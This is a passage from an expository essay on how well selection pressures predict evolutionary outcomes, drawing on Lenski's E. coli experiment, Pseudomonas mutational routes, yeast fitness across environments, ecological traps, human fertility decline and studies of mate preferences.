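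When all the hens in a cage come from the family-selected line, both the attackers and the victims have changed, so it is hard to tell whether fewer die because they peck less or because they are harder to kill. Housing both lines in the same cage would help. If Dekalb hens killed the family-selected birds as often as they killed each other, the family-selected line's advantage would come mainly from pecking less. If the family-selected birds survived better than the Dekalb hens in the mixed cage, part of the advantage would come from being harder to kill.

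## Whether the same selection gives the same result twice

Tryon bred one bright line of rats and one dull line, so his experiment can't show whether a second bright line would also have been keen on food and afraid of open spaces. To find out, a researcher has to start several populations alike and select them all in the same way. The differences among these replicate lines limit how well anyone can forecast a single line from its starting point and its selection pressure. If every line gets the same forecast, then

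average squared error = (forecast − average of the lines)² + variance among the lines

Knowing more about selection can reduce the first term to zero, but it can't change the second. When the outcomes are categories, the accuracy of a prediction can't exceed the share of the most common one. For example, if 15 of 24 lines evolve by the same genetic route, someone who has to name one route in advance for all of them can be right at most 63% of the time.

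A result may be hard to predict even if every line under the same selection produces it. If the Dekalb breeders had selected ten flocks in parallel, all ten might have become aggressive, and the breeders would have been just as surprised.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, genetically identical except for a harmless marker. Lenski (2017) describes the routine in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* Each population lives in its own flask with a little glucose. Every day the researchers move 1% of the bacteria to a fresh flask, where they multiply for about 6.7 generations until the glucose runs out. The bacteria don't exchange genes, so all the variation comes from new mutations. Every 500 generations the researchers also freeze samples, which they can revive later to compete against other bacteria or to restart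 evolution from that point. The populations had reached 73,500 generations when the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the experiment, according to *The stagnation paradox*.

Fitness here means how fast a population grows compared with a competitor in the same flask. After 50,000 generations, a typical population was about 70% fitter than the ancestor, and a typical pair of populations differed in fitness by only a few percent.

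The gains came quickly at first and then slowed. Researchers fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations, where t is the number of generations and w is fitness relative to the ancestor:

hyperbolic curve: w = 1 + 0.7007 × t ÷ (t + 4,431)

power law: w = (1 + 0.00515 × t)^0.095

The hyperbolic curve levels off at about 1.7, while the power law keeps rising, but ever more slowly. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) compared both curves with the results of more than 1,100 new competitions. It used nine of the populations, because the other three had changed in ways that made the standard test unusable.

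| Average gain in fitness | Hyperbolic curve | Power law | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generations 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Generations 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Whole period | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

Only the second row is a real forecast, because the curves had been fitted to data that included the earlier period. The power law did much better than the other curve on that forecast, and its error was small enough to be due to chance. Over the whole period, its prediction was 1.2 percentage points too low.

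The nine populations' gains had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, partly because of measurement error. By the formula above, the power law's typical error for a single population was √(1.2² + 1.3²), or about 1.8 points. Even a perfect forecast of the average would have had a typical error of about 1.3 points.

The power law extrapolates from earlier fitness measurements, and nobody could have calculated its two constants from the composition of the growth medium. It also does not capture differences between the populations. Three of the nine had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than normal, and these three were the fittest at every time point. Another population, Ara+1, was the least fit. Beneficial mutations usually help less-fit bacteria more, so Ara+1 should have been catching up, but it gained only 2.5%, the least of any population. Lenski and colleagues suspect that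 its earlier mutations had left it with fewer ways to improve.

### Fitness, genes and mutations

Bacteria with similar fitness can differ in other ways. The table combines figures from Lenski and from his student Blount's 2011 dissertation, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*.

| What changed | How often it repeated |
|---|---|
| Higher fitness on glucose | All 12 populations, by similar amounts |
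| Larger cells | All 12 |
| Loss of the ability to grow on ribose, a sugar | All 12 |
| More tightly coiled DNA | 10 of 12 |
| Greatly raised mutation rate | 6 of 12 |
| Growth on citrate in the presence of oxygen | 1 of 12 |
| Exactly the same mutation in two populations | Very rare |

The genes that change are less repeatable than traits but more repeatable than exact mutations. In populations with normal mutation rates, more than half of the mutations that altered a protein were in 2% of the genes. Someone with a list of those genes could therefore predict which genes would change in a thirteenth population far better than chance, but would almost never predict the exact DNA change. Many different mutations can disable or weaken the same gene with about the same effect on growth, so selection does not strongly favor one over the others.

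Another reason the bacterial populations had similar results on glucose is that they were tested on the sugar they evolved on. After 2,000 generations, changes in fitness varied about a hundred times more between populations when they were tested on maltose and lactose than on glucose.

### The population that ate citrate

In January 2003, a researcher noticed that one of the twelve flasks was much cloudier than the rest. The team assumed that other microbes had contaminated it, so they discarded the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000, but the flask turned cloudy again twenty days later.

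The bacteria were growing on citrate, which had been in every flask since 1988 at about 12 times the concentration of glucose. *E. coli* normally can't take up citrate when oxygen is present, and biologists use this to identify the species. Lenski's group had thought a population might evolve this ability, but couldn't predict which one or when. The first weak citrate users had appeared shortly before generation 31,500. In these cells, the duplication of a stretch of DNA had put a silent gene for importing citrate next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present.

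Restarting the flask was an accidental replay, and it gave the same result because the frozen sample already contained citrate users. Blount then deliberately replayed evolution from earlier samples to test two explanations. If citrate use needed only one extremely rare mutation, it should be equally likely to evolve from any starting point. If it also depended on earlier mutations, it should evolve more often from later samples.

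Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, which suggests a rate below about one in 3 trillion. He also found none among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 bacteria sampled in the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples produced citrate users significantly more often, though still rarely. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* reports the same pattern in three separate sets of replays. Biologists call this historical contingency, meaning that an outcome depends on particular earlier events that might not have happened.

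Earlier mutations could have made the citrate mutation more likely to occur, or more useful once it did. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, tested its usefulness by inserting an equivalent of the mutation into bacteria from different points in the population's history. The insertion seemed to raise the ancestor's fitness by about 1%, close to the smallest difference they could detect, and raised fitness by 2.4% in the type of cell where the mutation originally evolved. Among 23 other strains from the population's history, it clearly helped four and harmed eleven, five of those eleven by more than 20%.

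Using citrate might have helped the ancestor slightly, but available mutations that improved growth on glucose helped far more. Bacteria carrying those mutations would probably have outcompeted any early citrate user. Later, some of the winning mutations made citrate use harmful. Citrate use could succeed only in a strain where it was no longer harmful, and only after competition from other improvements had slowed. According to *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, an earlier mutation that helped the bacteria grow on acetate also helped the first weak citrate users survive.

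These experiments don't rule out a change in the mutation rate, because the researchers inserted the gene instead of waiting for it to arise by mutation. Blount concluded that the rate had risen. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) criticizes how Lenski's group has interpreted the case, but confirms that no other population in the experiment had evolved the ability after another 20 years.

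### Forecasting the wrinkly spreader

In *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, another bacterium, biologists know enough about the genes to try to predict which ones will mutate. In unshaken broth, the bacterium soon uses up the oxygen below the surface. Mutants called wrinkly spreaders then take over by forming a mat at the surface, held together by cellulose. They make too much cellulose because a mutation has left one of the cell's signaling enzymes permanently active.

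The mutation almost always affects one of three groups of genes, Wsp, Aws or Mws, though other routes can produce mutants of similar fitness. When Lind, Farr and Rainey (2015), in *Experimental evolution reveals hidden diversity in evolutionary pathways*, deleted all three groups, such mutants evolved by 13 other routes. The usual three are common because random mutations can easily activate them. Each contains a component that normally inhibits its enzyme, and a random mutation is much more likely to disable a component than to improve one.

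In *Predicting mutational routes to new adaptive phenotypes* (2019), Lind, Libby and colleagues built four models to predict how often each mutational route would produce a wrinkly spreader. The first was based on the assumption that longer stretches of DNA mutate more often, and the second on the number of genes.

The third was based on whether speeding up or slowing down each chemical reaction in a pathway would make the enzyme more active. In Wsp, slowing either of two reactions or speeding up any of four would do so, giving six ways to produce a wrinkly spreader. Aws has four and Mws has three.

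The fourth model allowed one mutation to affect several reactions, by different amounts. For each pathway it added up, over all the possible combinations of changes,

P(combination occurs) × P(wrinkly spreader, given that combination)

Nobody had measured the reaction speeds, so the researchers drew 1,000 random sets of speeds and starting concentrations. They applied each combination of changes to every set and counted how often the enzyme became more active.

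To test the forecasts without interference from selection, they made strains that each had only one of the three pathways. They also linked the cellulose genes to a gene for antibiotic resistance, so that any new wrinkly spreader would survive the antibiotic. They grew the strains in shaken broth, where forming a mat gives no advantage, and counted the resistant mutants. The table gives each rate relative to Aws.

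| Basis of the forecast | Wsp | Aws | Mws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of DNA | 3.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Number of genes | 2.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Number of reactions, all changes equally likely | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Simulated reactions | 1.5 to 1.9 | 1 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Measured rate | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 |

Every model ranked Wsp first, but Aws produced mutants almost twice as often. The reason was a mutational hotspot, a place in the DNA that changes unusually often. Of the 41 Aws mutants, 20 had lost the same 33 letters of DNA. When the researchers made changes at this hotspot five times as likely in the fourth model, its results matched all the measured ratios. This match was a retrodiction, since they had already seen the mutants. They still can't explain why this deletion is so common. A similar one nearby is ten times rarer, even though it lies between longer repeated sequences, which should make it more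 likely.

The fourth model was better at predicting which genes would mutate. It correctly identified the genes that would mutate most often in Wsp and Aws. It also predicted mutations in two Wsp genes where mutations had not been seen to cause wrinkly spreaders before. It was less successful for Mws, where most mutations changed how two parts of a protein fit together instead of disabling one of them.

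Under natural selection in still broth, 15 of 24 wrinkly spreaders (62.5%) came from Wsp. This is close to the 50 to 58% that the fourth model's ratios imply, but only because two errors canceled out, so this experiment alone would not have revealed them. The model left out the hotspot, which made Aws mutants more common, and fitness, which made them less common because they compete poorly against the usual Wsp mutants. Fitness also explains why the Wsp gene that mutated most often without selection, in 15 of 46 mutants, was mutated in none of the 24. Lind and colleagues had no way to predict these fitness differences.

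### Guppies without their predators

Wild guppies in Trinidad are a harder test of repeatability than bacteria in flasks, which start out almost identical and live in conditions that change little. Waterfalls keep most predatory fish out of the upper streams, and *Gene flow from an adaptively divergent source causes rescue* reports that guppies above and below the falls differ in mostly the same ways in separate rivers. *How Reproductive Ecology Contributes to the Spread of a Globally Invasive Fish* reports that guppies living with many predators mature sooner and have more, smaller offspring.

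According to life-history theory, selection favors early breeding where predators kill mostly adults, because a guppy that waits may die before it breeds. David Reznick, Heather Bryga and John Endler studied guppies that had been moved away from a predator that eats adults, to a stream where the only other fish was a killifish that eats mainly young guppies. From this theory, they predicted that the guppies would evolve to mature later and have fewer, larger offspring. They reported in 1990 that the guppies had changed as predicted after 11 years, or 30 to 60 generations.

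A difference like this could also be a direct effect of the new stream, for example if guppies grow more slowly where food is scarce. To check, researchers usually raise fish from both places in the same laboratory conditions and compare their grandchildren, as *The Evolution of Senescence and Post-Reproductive Lifespan in Guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* did for wild populations from two rivers. Reznick's group also raised descendants of the moved guppies in the laboratory, and the differences persisted.

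This was a real prediction about the direction of change, but not a very risky one, because biologists had already seen the same pattern in natural streams. There is also some doubt about the cause. According to *Morphological and functional maturity of the oral jaws covary with offspring size*, guppies in streams with few predators face more competition, which also favors slower maturity and larger offspring. If competition is the cause, the prediction might fail in a stream with few predators but plenty of food.

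### Population size and starting genes

The moved guppies already differed genetically, so selection could start at once. In Lenski's bacteria, selection had to wait for mutations. The length of the wait depends on the mutation supply, which is the number of new mutations per generation. It equals the population's size multiplied by its mutation rate.

Wrinkly spreaders arise at a rate of about 1 in 100 million cells, and a flask ends up with more than 10 billion cells. Each flask should therefore produce 100 or more of these mutants, which then compete, and the fittest types win. In a population of 10 million there would usually be none, and the first to appear might face no competitors at the surface. Each type should then win about as often as it arises by mutation, with about 59% of winners from Aws and 34% from Wsp. The most likely winner should therefore be Wsp in a large population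 and Aws in a very small one, even though the selection pressure is the same.

Pearless and Freed (2024), in *Unravelling the factors of evolutionary repeatability*, conclude that larger populations are more likely to evolve in parallel, but the relationship isn't always that simple. Vogwill, Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Divergent evolution peaks under intermediate population bottlenecks during bacterial experimental evolution*, exposed hundreds of bacterial populations to antibiotics and regularly cut them down to different sizes. Severe cuts slowed adaptation but didn't make parallel changes across the whole genome less likely. In the resistance genes, however, strongly beneficial mutations dominated after severe or mild cuts but not after intermediate ones.

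Starting genes can matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on what is being forecast. The LTEE, the website for Lenski's project, describes an experiment that used bacteria from his populations as founders. Differences in the founders' fitness affected early evolution, but after 500 generations in a new environment, populations with different mixes of founders no longer differed in fitness. *Extending evolutionary forecasts across bacterial species* notes, however, that even fairly small differences in history can change how populations later adapt.

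The usual explanation is epistasis, meaning that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. The citrate mutation is an extreme case, since it slightly helped some strains and severely harmed others. Without epistasis, a beneficial mutation would help equally whenever it arose, so the order of events would matter much less. Epistasis could also make fitness easier to forecast, because if mutations help less-fit populations more, populations that fall behind should tend to catch up. But Lenski and colleagues found no significant tendency for less-fit populations to gain more between generations 40,000 and 60,000, and the differences in fitness among the nine populations did not shrink.

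### When more data would help

A researcher with frozen samples can rerun the same population several times to tell whether a forecast failed because of chance or missing information. If the reruns agree with one another but not with the forecast, the forecast is missing something measurable. For example, nobody foresaw the *Pseudomonas* hotspot, but it appeared repeatedly once researchers sequenced enough mutants, and they can now account for it.

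Finding such hotspots can take a lot of data. *Distribution of mutation rates challenges evolutionary predictability* calculates that estimating how often each gene will be involved requires sequencing far more mutants than biologists had thought. It also finds that uneven mutation rates limit forecasts of individual mutations, but not forecasts of which genes will be involved, if each gene has many possible beneficial mutations.

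If reruns give different results, measuring the starting population in more detail won't show which result the next run will give. The best forecast is then a probability, which more reruns make more accurate. In 1988 nobody could have known which of Lenski's twelve flasks would evolve citrate users, because the deciding mutations had not happened yet. By generation 33,000, testing a frozen sample from that flask for citrate use would have shown that it had evolved them.

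## What evolved traits do in a new environment

The twelve bacterial populations in Lenski's flasks became about equally good at growing on glucose but varied much more on maltose, even though maltose is just two glucose units joined together. According to the LTEE's *Repeatability of Evolution*, some can no longer grow on maltose at all. The mutations that caused this loss also made the bacteria resistant to phage lambda, a virus that was never in the flasks.

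In *Adaptation and Divergence in Experimental Populations of the Bacterium Escherichia coli*, Travisano (1993) tested bacteria from the twelve populations on twelve nutrients after 2,000 generations. The populations fell into at least six groups, which seemed to have improved their glucose uptake in different ways. But when Travisano selected twelve new populations on maltose, they continued to perform similarly on glucose. Someone who knew only which sugar each set had evolved on would have had no reason to expect this asymmetry.

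These differences matter less once selection begins in the new environment. Travisano started three new populations from each of the glucose-selected ones and grew all 36 on maltose for 1,000 generations. By the end, adaptation to maltose affected their fitness almost five times as much as the population they came from did.

### Equal at home, different elsewhere

The environment determines how much each of a mutation's effects matters. With two traits, a simple model is

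fitness = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the mutation's effects on the traits, and e₁ and e₂ are the weights of those traits in a particular environment. The table shows three invented mutants, with the weights for each environment in brackets.

| Mutant | Effects (p₁, p₂) | Home (1, 0.01) | Slightly changed home (1, 0.05) | Salty medium (0.2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
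| B | 10, −20 | 9.8 | 9 | −18 |
| C | 8, 5 | 8.05 | 8.25 | 6.6 |

In the home environment, selection favors A and B almost equally because the second trait hardly matters there. In salty medium, B does very poorly, and C, the worst of the three in the home environment, does best.

Mutations that are about equally useful in one environment can have very different effects in another. In yeast, the genes *PDE2* and *GPB2* both restrain the same signaling pathway, and disabling either one helps the yeast about equally when glucose is scarce. But only the *PDE2* mutants do very badly in salty medium.

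### Yeast away from home

*Chance and Necessity in the Pleiotropic Consequences of Adaptation for Budding Yeast* (Jerison, Nguyen Ba and colleagues, 2020) measured how far the selection pressure in one environment determines fitness in others. The researchers started 20 yeast populations in each of 11 environments, which differed in temperature, salt, acidity and other conditions. After about 700 generations, they took one clone from each of the 213 remaining populations and compared its fitness with its ancestor's. The main comparison used eight quite different environments.

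On average, the environment where a clone had evolved accounted for 34% of the variation in fitness. Differences between clones that had evolved under the same conditions accounted for another 65%, and measurement error for very little. The 34% relies on the average fitness of clones that the researchers had already tested, so someone who knew only that a population had evolved in salty medium would probably predict fitness less accurately.

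The loss of a "killer virus" explains part of the 65%. The virus makes its host produce a toxin and protects the host from it. The ancestor carried the virus, but some clones from every home environment had lost it, and these clones were 10 to 40% less fit than the ancestor in three of the test environments. They could grow well there, but the ancestor poisoned them during the competition, so the relevant part of the new environment was the neighbors, as with the Dekalb hens.

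One extra test, such as measuring fitness at low temperature, would have revealed which clones had lost the virus. Using the most common mutations and the number of chromosome sets as predictors, along with the home environment, raised the share of variation explained to about 60%. *Evolution of haploid and diploid populations* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) also found that mutations in the same gene tended to have similar effects in other environments. Knowing what had changed in the cell therefore improved on predictions based only on the environment that had selected for the change.

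Jerison's populations typically became specialists, losing fitness in some of the other environments. But almost every environment also produced some clones that gained fitness across a whole range of salt, temperature or acidity. Specialists were rare in *Dynamics and variability in the pleiotropic effects of adaptation* (Bakerlee, Phillips and colleagues, 2021), in which 172 yeast populations evolved in three environments and were tested in five. Most populations improved even in environments where they had not evolved, although a substantial fraction got worse at 21 °C. All five environments were versions of one rich medium, so they may have been more alike than Jerison's. Fitness still varied more between replicate populations in new environments than in the one where they had evolved, and the variation tended to grow over the 1,000 generations. Forecasts for a new environment may therefore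 become less reliable the longer selection continues in the original one.

### Forecasting from small changes

Mutants A and B in the table above are hard to tell apart in their home environment, where they differ by 0.2, but a slight change in conditions widens the gap to 1. Kinsler, Geiler-Samerotte and Petrov (2020) used small changes like this to predict how mutants would do in very different conditions (*Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy*).

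Researchers measured the fitness of 292 yeast mutants in 45 environments. The mutants came from an experiment in which yeast got a limited amount of glucose every 48 hours, and most had a single beneficial mutation. Twenty-five of the environments were close to the original: nine repeated the original conditions on different occasions, and 16 had small changes, such as a different amount of glucose. The other 20 differed more from the original. Some had added salt or drugs, for example, or six days between feedings.

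The researchers then looked for the smallest set of hidden traits that could reproduce the results from the 25 nearby environments. They used singular value decomposition, a standard way of summarizing a large table with a few columns of numbers. They could distinguish eight traits from measurement noise. The first was in effect a mutant's average fitness in its home environment, and it accounted for 95% of the variation in the nearby environments.

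These measurements gave each mutant's effects (the p values), but to find the weights (the e values) in a distant environment, the researchers had to test some mutants there. They used 60 mutants to work out the weights and then forecast the fitness of the other 232. In the invented example, testing A and B in salty medium would show that the weights are 0.2 and 1, which is enough to calculate the 6.6 for C without testing C there.

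Kinsler and colleagues scored the forecasts with a version of the skill formula given earlier, using the average fitness in each environment as the baseline. The scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.95 across the 20 distant environments and averaged 0.74. In very salty medium, a forecast based on the first trait alone was worse than the baseline, but using all eight traits raised the score to 0.72. Some traits mattered much more in distant environments than in nearby ones. The three smallest traits added only about 1% to the explained variation in the nearby environments, but leaving them out of the forecast for six-day feeding lowered its score from 0.46 to 0.25.

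The forecasts also needed a lot of data. With ten nearby environments instead of 25, the average score fell to 0.65, and with only two types of mutation among the 60 training mutants it fell to 0.50.

In *Genotype-fitness mapping of adaptive mutants reveals shifting low-dimensional structure across divergent environments*, Ghosh, Kinsler and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach with about 4,000 mutants. They made the same set of small changes to three starting environments: feeding every two days, feeding every day, and salty medium. For the mutants they examined first, only three or four hidden traits had detectable effects in each starting environment, and these traits were only partly the same across the three. The effects of the small changes also depended on the starting environment. Adding a little ethanol helped one mutant in salty medium, harmed it under daily feeding and made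 almost no difference under two-day feeding.

Ghosh and colleagues also used data from each new environment to refit the weights. In their commentary *Does adaption require a complex symphony*, Udekwu and Marx (2026) say that the hidden traits are in some sense a "retrodiction". Kinsler's model made real forecasts for the 232 mutants whose results in distant environments it had not used. But neither method could have forecast the effect of salt before anyone had grown some of the mutants in it.

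### Insects that mistake roads for water

Animals often choose where to feed or breed by a cue that used to indicate a good place. If the environment changes so that the cue leads them to a worse place than others available, biologists call this an ecological trap.

Many aquatic insects find water by detecting horizontally polarized light. Sunlight vibrates in all directions at right angles to its path, but after reflecting off water it vibrates mostly horizontally. *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap* explains that this polarization was historically a reliable guide to water, where the insects feed, mate and lay their eggs. Smooth, dark artificial surfaces polarize light in the same way. *Method to improve the survival of night-swarming mayflies near bridges* lists asphalt roads, solar panels, glass buildings, black plastic sheeting and gravestones as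 examples.

The mayfly *Ephoron virgo* swarms over rivers such as the Danube at night. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* describes how a bridge's lamps and the polarized light reflected from its asphalt both attract the mayflies. Any eggs they lay on the road are lost.

Selection favors mayflies that lay their eggs in water. Someone who knew only this would expect them to avoid roads. Someone who also knew that mayflies find water by the polarized light it reflects could have listed the dangerous surfaces in advance, but would still have missed the lamps, whose light is unpolarized. Their attraction to lamps also suggests a remedy. The researchers found that even a fairly weak torch beam attracted mayflies under the brighter bridge lamps, and they propose hanging a row of small lamps above the river to keep the insects over the water.

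### Forecasting which species will be trapped

People seem to have learned about the bridges by seeing the swarms, since the evidence includes anecdotes and press reports. Predicting a trap is harder, and attempts so far are mostly theoretical.

*Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and Swearer, 2015) simulated a species in a network of habitat patches, some of which were traps. As expected, the traps did the most damage when they were common, attractive and very harmful. The model also made a less obvious prediction, which researchers could test on real species, that those with high intrinsic fitness would be the most susceptible. However, forecasters can use the model only if they already know how attractive a trap is, which depends on the cues the animal uses.

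*Trapped by habitat choice* uses the way animals choose their habitat to predict whether they will fall into a trap and how long it will last. Animals that judge how well they perform in each place should avoid traps unless they judge badly. If they inherit a fixed preference, a trap can last a long time. If they prefer the kind of place where they grew up, the trap should be less stable, because a few will end up in the better habitat by mistake and their offspring will then prefer it. All three types of animal could be under the same selection pressure to live where they reproduce best.

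*Wild canids and the ecological traps facing the climate change and deforestation* predicts that rapid habitat change in the Amazon will trap two members of the dog family, the crab-eating fox and, probably more severely, the less adaptable bush dog. A third species, the short-eared dog, appears to depend on the forest itself. The forecast can't be tested yet, and it is too vague to test easily, because the animals could decline simply from losing their forest, without preferring the wrong places. A stronger forecast would name the cue, the place it will lead the animals to and a better place they will pass up.

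There is thus little evidence that biologists can predict which species will be trapped. To test this, they would need to publish a list of predictions that included species they expected to escape, and then check every species on it. A collection of known traps isn't enough, because it leaves out the animals that used a similar cue and came to no harm.

### Human fertility

Human reproduction, which often comes up in arguments about AI, also went against what the selection pressure alone would suggest. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* describes two changes. Between the late 1800s and about 1970, women in most European countries went from typically having more than five children to having fewer than three. After that, they often had fewer than two and also started later, with first births now at around age 30 in countries such as Germany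 and Spain. Living standards rose during both changes. Biologists expect animals to have more young when resources are plentiful, so a forecast on that basis would have wrongly predicted that women would have more children.

Falling death rates explain some of the first change. *Health Transitions and the Rise of Modern Contraceptive Prevalence* reports that births generally decline only after deaths do, and that deaths fell first among the young. A couple who lose half their children need six births to raise three, but only three births if all the children survive. Falling death rates can't explain families with fewer than two children, though.

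One evolutionary explanation for fertility decline is that selection gave people a desire for sex and an inclination to care for the resulting children, rather than a precise desire for a certain number of children. This was enough as long as sex regularly led to pregnancy. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists a version of this idea under the name "adaptive lag", in which modern contraception separated sex from reproduction. People still desired sex, but that desire had less effect on how many children they had.

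Modern contraception does not appear to be the main cause of fertility decline. *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics* points out that Europe's decline began about two centuries before the pill went on sale, and that fertility remains high on average in sub-Saharan Africa, although modern contraception is accessible in many parts of the region. Couples in Europe must have had other ways to limit births and a reason to use them.

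That reason may involve status. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* describes the argument that wealth and status used to help children survive, so selection favored people who wanted them for themselves and their children. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on a child's education and prospects, which leaves less for additional children. Wealthier parents now often have fewer children, but of higher status. On this account, people still want status, but its link to the number of surviving children has disappeared or even reversed.

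The evidence for a reversal is less consistent in individual communities. Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2015), in *Fertility decline and the changing dynamics of wealth, status and inequality*, agree that the positive association of wealth and status with fertility tends to reverse as fertility declines. But in 22 rural Polish communities partway through that decline, wealth and status generally had opposite effects on fertility, and the associations varied between communities. A forecaster who treated wealth and status as a single motive would have missed these differences.

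### Cues and selection pressures as predictors

For predicting what the mayflies would do, knowing the cue was clearly more useful than knowing the selection pressure. The pressure indicates what the behavior used to achieve, but many cues could have guided that behavior, and each would fail in different places. If mayflies found water by its smell, for example, a dry road would not mislead them, although the pressure to lay eggs in water would be the same.

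The advantage is smaller when an organism uses several cues and nobody knows how it weighs them. *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* reports that it is still unclear how much these insects rely on polarization compared with other signs of water. A dragonfly that also checks another property might inspect a shiny gravestone and leave. Researchers can test how the insects weigh the cues by offering surfaces where some cues indicate water and others don't.

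A forecaster also has to know how the environment will change. Someone in 1750 who understood human motives perfectly could have predicted that people would still want sex and status if these stopped leading to more children. But to predict that fertility would fall, they would also have needed some idea of how child mortality, work and education would change. The yeast researchers had the same problem with salt, and solved it by first testing 60 mutants in salt.

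## The predictions of evolutionary psychology

Unlike breeders, who know their own selection rule, evolutionary psychologists have to infer the selection pressure, because most of the selection they study happened long ago. They start with a problem that ancestral humans probably faced, such as avoiding sex with close relatives, and work out what psychological mechanism would have solved it with the information available then. They then predict how people with that mechanism would behave today, and test the prediction on living people.

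Each of these steps can go wrong. Our ancestors may not have faced the problem, they may have solved it some other way, or the mechanism may work differently in modern conditions. A failed prediction doesn't show which step was wrong. Optimality models have a similar weakness, but biologists can measure some of the quantities in them, such as how long a crab takes to open a mussel. Nobody can measure how much women gained from being choosy about mates 100,000 years ago.

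In 1972 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that the sex that invests more in its offspring should be choosier about mates, and much of the research on human mating starts from this argument. A woman's minimum investment in a child is a pregnancy, and before baby formula it usually included nursing. A man's minimum investment is far smaller.

### What men and women say they want

In 1989 David Buss used this reasoning to predict that women would value a partner's ability to provide resources more than men would, and that men would value youth and good looks more, as signs of fertility. He surveyed over 10,000 people in 37 cultures. Women rated "good financial prospects" as more important than men did in 36 of the 37, and men rated "good looks" as more important than women did in 34.

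For the next two decades, researchers mostly argued over these same data. In *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Across 45 Countries* (2020), Walter, Conroy-Beam and colleagues collected new answers from 14,399 people. On a scale from 1 to 7, women wanted a partner whose financial prospects rated 5.48 on average, and men wanted 5.11. For physical attractiveness, the averages were 5.85 for men and 5.56 for women. Both differences are close to 0.3 standard deviations. If you picked a man and a woman at random, the woman would want a partner with better financial prospects than the man would about 58% of the time.

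The difference in partners' ages was much larger. Women's partners were on average 2.4 years older, and men's partners were 2.3 years younger. But both sexes wanted kindness, intelligence and health more than money or looks. A statistical model that used all five preferences predicted a person's sex correctly only 63% of the time.

Buss predicted, before he had the data, that men would care more about looks and women more about money. This was a fairly safe prediction, because most people in his own society already believed it. His prediction that the differences would appear almost everywhere was riskier.

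The rival social role theory of Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood also predicts sex differences in mate preferences. It holds that men's greater upper-body strength and women's pregnancies led societies to divide work between the sexes, usually giving men more status and income. Women who depend on a husband's income have good reason to care about it, even if they have no evolved preference for rich men. Social role theory also predicts that the differences will shrink as the sexes become more equal, whereas Buss's theory makes no prediction about that.

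Walter and colleagues found that the age gap between partners was smaller in more equal countries, on every measure of equality they tried. Among the differences in preferences, only the one for financial prospects was smaller, and only on one of the measures. Social role theory therefore predicted people's actual partners better than their stated preferences.

Evolutionary psychologists had also made a prediction that was neither common knowledge nor shared by social role theory. In 1993 Steven Gangestad and Buss argued that people should value good looks more where infectious disease is common, because looks would indicate resistance to disease. They found this pattern in the 37-culture data. In the new data, none of three measures of disease predicted how much people wanted an attractive partner. National averages may be a poor measure of the diseases people actually encounter, but that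 problem would apply to the original study too.

### Whether the preferences affect whom people want

Selection can shape a mate preference only if the preference affected whom our ancestors mated with. *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) tested whether stated preferences have such an effect today. Reviewers approved the design and analysis before the researchers collected any data.

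In the study, 10,358 people in 43 countries rated how desirable 35 traits would be in an ideal partner, on a scale from 1 to 11. They then rated their actual partner on the same traits and reported how they felt about that person. Single people rated whoever they would most like to be with. The researchers could therefore compare people's stated preference for a trait, which is how desirable they rated it, with their revealed preference, which is how strongly the trait predicted their feelings about a real person.

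| Heterosexual participants | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preference for attractiveness | 8.73 | 8.35 | 0.22 standard deviations |
| Stated preference for earning potential | 7.50 | 8.74 | 0.71 standard deviations |
| Revealed preference for attractiveness | 0.46 | 0.45 | Not detectable |
| Revealed preference for earning potential | 0.27 | 0.28 | Not detectable |

Both sexes underestimated how strongly they responded to looks, women more so than men. Women ranked "sexy" 23rd of 35 traits in an ideal partner, but it was the fifth-best predictor of their feelings. Women also slightly overestimated how much earning potential mattered to them, while men slightly underestimated it.

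People's individual ideals had some predictive value. The closer a partner's pattern of traits was to a participant's own distinctive ideals, the more positive the participant felt, with an effect of 0.19 (1 would be a perfect association). This fell to 0.11 when the researchers accounted for how well the partner matched the average person's ideal. That match had a larger effect, 0.34, so people tended to be happiest with partners who had the traits that almost everyone wants.

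For single traits, the effect was tiny. When a person wanted a particular trait more than other people did, its influence on their feelings increased by an average of 0.04. A study would need about 4,475 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and no earlier study had nearly that many.

These results don't prove that men and women choose partners in the same way. Most participants were already in a relationship, so women who had ruled out poor men from the start would have had no poor partner to rate. Participants also rated their partners' traits themselves, and people in love may give generous ratings. Still, the theory is about what people respond to in a mate, and the large difference in what men and women said about money did not appear in their responses to real people.

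### Shifts over the menstrual cycle

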